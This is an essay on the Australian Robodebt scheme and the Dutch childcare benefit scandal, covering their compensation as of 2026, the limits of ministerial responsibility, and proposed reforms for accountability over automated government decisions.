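The public has paid most of the cost. In 2020 the government cancelled the remaining debts and began to refund the money it had collected. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million. The settlement covered interest on the money the government had taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, and came with declarations that some of the decisions were invalid. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September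 2024, after Holmes had revealed much more about what officials knew.

The court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, and the government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The total is up to A$548.5 million with legal and administrative costs, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). People who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who wanted an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

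### How Dutch parents came under suspicion

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose some of the applications to check. The model learned from earlier cases which features were associated with errors, gave each application a score, and sent the highest-scoring applications to officials. One of the features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

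In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although it did not need them to assess childcare benefit. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Since the state pays such a fine to itself, the fine's main value is probably the public finding that comes with it.

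A high score did not by itself stop a family's benefit. An official had to review the file but could not see why the model had flagged it, Amnesty International reported in 2021. An official who knows only that a model rated a family high-risk has a reason to distrust the family but no way to test that reason.

Staff also chose many targets without the model, so a better model would not have helped the parents affected. Fraud teams investigated childminding agencies and sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used one before looking at the families individually. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised one such case involving more than 200 families.

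The rules then made a small mistake ruinous. Suppose a mother received €12,000 towards childcare in a year and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but could prove that she had paid only €900. The tax authority would reclaim the full €12,000 rather than make a small, proportionate reduction. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. If officials also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they would refuse her a normal payment plan.

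Parents found it very hard to contest the decision. Letters often did not explain what was missing, and parents who asked for their files could wait a long time for pages that officials had largely blacked out. Judges who accepted the strict reading had little room to help a parent who had made a small error. The parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials called its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government.

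The Dutch and Australian schemes therefore failed at different stages. In Robodebt, the calculation was wrong. In the Dutch scheme, a model flagged people as suspect, officials decided how to respond, and the law allowed them to reclaim the entire benefit.

### A cabinet resigns and its prime minister returns

Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, had already resigned in December 2019. The rest of the government resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the committee's report. Prime Minister Mark Rutte said that the cabinet was ultimately responsible for a system that had failed innocent people. Eric Wiebes, the economy minister, who had held Snel's job before him, left immediately, while the other ministers stayed on as caretakers.

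The cabinet gave up only two months of full powers by resigning, because an election was already due on 17 March. A Dutch caretaker cabinet handles current and urgent business, and parliament can declare that other subjects must wait for the next government. Rutte's ministers therefore kept running the pandemic response and the compensation of the parents whose treatment had led them to resign. This was awkward but sensible, because someone had to approve the parents' payments.

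Rutte's party won the election with 34 seats, one more than before. In April 2021 parliament censured him over his account of the coalition talks, and a motion of no confidence narrowly failed. Notes from the talks had suggested finding a job elsewhere for Pieter Omtzigt, an MP who had done much to expose the scandal. On 10 January 2022 Rutte took office again with the same four parties, after nearly a year as a caretaker.

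The pandemic dominated the election, and the affected parents were a tiny share of the electorate. People who thought Rutte had handled the pandemic well could not vote for that and against his record on benefits. This limits how far the outcome can be defended as democracy working as intended, even though the cabinet accepted responsibility and voters knew about the scandal when they chose Rutte.

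The resignation also did not affect some of the people who had been in charge. Labour had governed with Rutte from 2012 to 2017, when the tax authority did much of the damage, but was in opposition by 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, social affairs minister in that earlier cabinet, gave up the Labour leadership the day before the 2021 cabinet resigned. He did so under political pressure; a cabinet's collective responsibility does not cover members of earlier cabinets.

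### Dutch compensation at the end of 2026

About 69,000 people applied for redress by the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, up from estimates of closer to 26,000 at the time of the resignation. Each recognised parent gets back the wrongly reclaimed benefit and receives at least €30,000 in total, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). By February 2026 all of them had had a full assessment, but about 7,400 had objected to the result.

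Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim further damages. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 parents had applied by March and 3,300 had received compensation. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that works out each person's actual losses, and the committee would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes, which mostly pay standard amounts.

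Even these are too slow. One of them, run by a foundation, handles about 300 cases a month and needs to handle at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the junior minister who has to speed it up, was a legal adviser at the tax authority in 2017. That year she wrote a memo saying the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

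Fixed amounts also leave disputes about who suffered what. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of an affected mother. Over eight benefit years the tax authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from her, some of it rightly. In 2017 it began taking part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. The state eventually paid her €197,092, and between €6,000 and €8,000 to each child under a separate scheme.

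The judges described the children's payments as a helping hand, not compensation for their actual losses. They held that the state should have considered the children's interests when it let the debts pile up. They also called the family exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

### Why both conventions fell short

Individual ministerial responsibility assumes that the minister knew or should have known. This works fairly well in a department that runs on files, because the people whose job is to pass bad news up tend to do so. Robodebt shows how easily that process fails. One official removed the mention of averaging from the paper, others changed their minds about the law, department heads certified the result, and the minister relied on them. Monash Lens argues that a careful minister can always escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". Kilgour's report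 does not go that far, but it accepts that a busy minister may rely on the department's assurance without checking it.

An automated system gives the minister something besides officials to rely on. If a caseworker invents a debt, her manager may notice that she is acting differently from her colleagues. When a program produces false debts across the whole caseload, managers have no correct decisions to compare them with, and the department can report that every case went through the approved process. The minister may then truthfully say that neither the officials nor the system gave any warning.

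That excuse gets weaker with time, because Porter and Tudge had angry claimants and newspaper stories to go on, while Morrison had an early plan and a misleading paper. When Human Services brought in the consultancy PwC in 2017, its presentation to the minister set out the scheme's operational failings in full, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. It would make sense to judge ministers more strictly on what they did after the first credible reports of harm than on whether they foresaw the harm.

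Collective resignation let the Dutch cabinet publicly accept responsibility without waiting for proof of what each minister knew. For the same reason, the resignation did not have to attach blame to anyone. A minister who had tried to help the parents resigned alongside ministers who had ignored them, and any of them could return to office. The resignation also did not by itself change the rule, find the victims or pay them.

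By the time a government admits the harm, the minister who approved the system has also usually left the post, and a successor answers questions about it. Both conventions are tied to the office a minister holds, so they work poorly on ministers who have left that office.

### Naming a minister for each system

Responsibility for Robodebt was split between the department that made the policy and the one that ran the program, each with its own minister. A public register could name one minister for every automated system, and each successor could be required to accept responsibility for it in writing within, say, 90 days. The Albanian court remarked that responsibility stays with the office that holds the power, and a register would let members of the public look up which minister that is.

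Naming a responsible minister would achieve little unless the minister also had to do something specific that others can check. Morrison's name was on the cabinet paper, and the public knew who the Dutch prime minister was. The minister could, for example, sign a yearly statement of which law authorises the system, how many decisions in a random sample were wrong, and how many cases the department lost on appeal. A minister who signed a false statement, or never asked for the sample, would find it much harder to say that nobody had warned them. Australia's 2026 disability law instead gives this responsibility to an agency's chief executive, who does not answer questions in parliament as a minister does.

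Some ministers would avoid useful automation in response. That is a real drawback, but a minister unwilling to sign such a statement probably should not be running the system.

### Obtaining and publishing legal advice

The Royal Commission recommended that every new spending proposal include a statement on whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the point go to cabinet with it. Kilgour thought the most obvious and effective safeguard was a formal opinion from an independent lawyer. The prime minister's department told her in February 2026 that the government had implemented the cabinet recommendations.

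This reform would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt, and it is cheap. But a department can get the answer it wants by choosing what to ask. Holmes found that Social Services' 2017 advice, which supported the scheme, was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. Officials then withheld from the Ombudsman the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the 2014 advice concerned essentially the same scheme. So the lawyer's instructions should accompany the opinion.

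Publication goes further than the Australian recommendations. Governments object that lawyers will write less frankly if opponents can read every doubt, and that officials may stop asking for written advice. Publishing the question and the conclusion but keeping litigation tactics private would avoid most of these problems. Claimants such as Sam would at least know that somebody had asked whether averaging was legal.

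Legal advice can stop an unlawful scheme, but it is much less help against a cruel one that the courts have accepted, as in the Dutch case. A lawyer asked in 2016 whether the tax authority could reclaim a full year's benefit over a small error would have had to say that the highest administrative court allowed it.

### Paying people before settling blame

In 2021 the Australian claimants received only interest on money that was already theirs, and the judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The much larger payment came after a royal commission had investigated the government. People should not have to wait for an inquiry into what officials knew before they are compensated for a false debt.

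The Dutch minimum of €30,000 comes closer to compensation without proof of fault. A parent has to show that the tax authority wronged them, but not which official did it or what that official knew. The Joop opinion article *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* objects that standard amounts treat someone who spent two years in trouble much like someone who spent 16. That is fair, but the 15-year queue for individual calculations suggests that calculating every parent's loss individually would have been worse. A quick standard payment that still lets parents claim more seems the best compromise, provided the government hires enough people to handle those claims.

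Such payments do not hold anyone accountable. They might make it easier for a government to treat harm as a routine expense, especially if the money comes from the general budget. Charging part of the payments to the department that ran the system would give its managers a reason to look for errors early, though a future minister would have to find the savings.

### What suppliers should owe

Making suppliers liable would have changed little in either scandal, because Australian officials designed Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority ran its own model. Supplier liability matters more when governments buy models from outside companies, since a fault in the product could cause thousands of wrong decisions. A supplier could reasonably pay for defects it hid or should have found, but it should not pay for a minister's use of a working product without legal authority. Ministers should not be able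 to use the contract to avoid responsibility before parliament.

A duty to disclose may be more useful than a duty to pay. PwC's 2017 engagement letter provided for a final report on Robodebt. Kilgour concluded that a senior Human Services official had probably told the firm not to deliver it, for fear that journalists would obtain it through a leak or a freedom-of-information request. The presentation to the minister contained the same criticisms, but cabinet secrecy was likely to protect it from disclosure. If the contract had also required PwC to send serious findings to the auditor-general, the department could not have kept them secret by declining the report.

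### Letting parliament see the records

Parliament can hold a minister responsible only for what it can find out. The Royal Commission recommended that departments open their algorithms and business rules to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Holmes also proposed that a document should no longer be kept secret merely because it is a cabinet document, and that governments should have to give a specific public-interest reason for withholding it. The Australian government did not accept this proposal.

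Dutch MPs have a constitutional right to information from ministers, but Omtzigt and a few colleagues spent years getting the facts. Until 2021 the government commonly refused to release officials' internal policy discussions, a practice known as the Rutte doctrine after the prime minister. When it resigned, the government promised to end the practice, which may prove to be one of the more useful results of the resignation.

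MPs scrutinising an automated system usually need evidence of how its decisions turned out before they need its code. Anyone could have understood Robodebt's arithmetic from one worked example. Parliament would have learned more from the number of debts that shrank or disappeared when claimants produced payslips, the tribunal cases the department lost, and complaints from its front-line staff. A parliamentary committee could receive this information every quarter, with names removed, and hear commercially sensitive details in private. For a self-learning model, the committee would also need a list of the model's features and a comparison of how often it flagged different groups, since nobody could have seen the role of nationality in the Dutch case from one parent's file.
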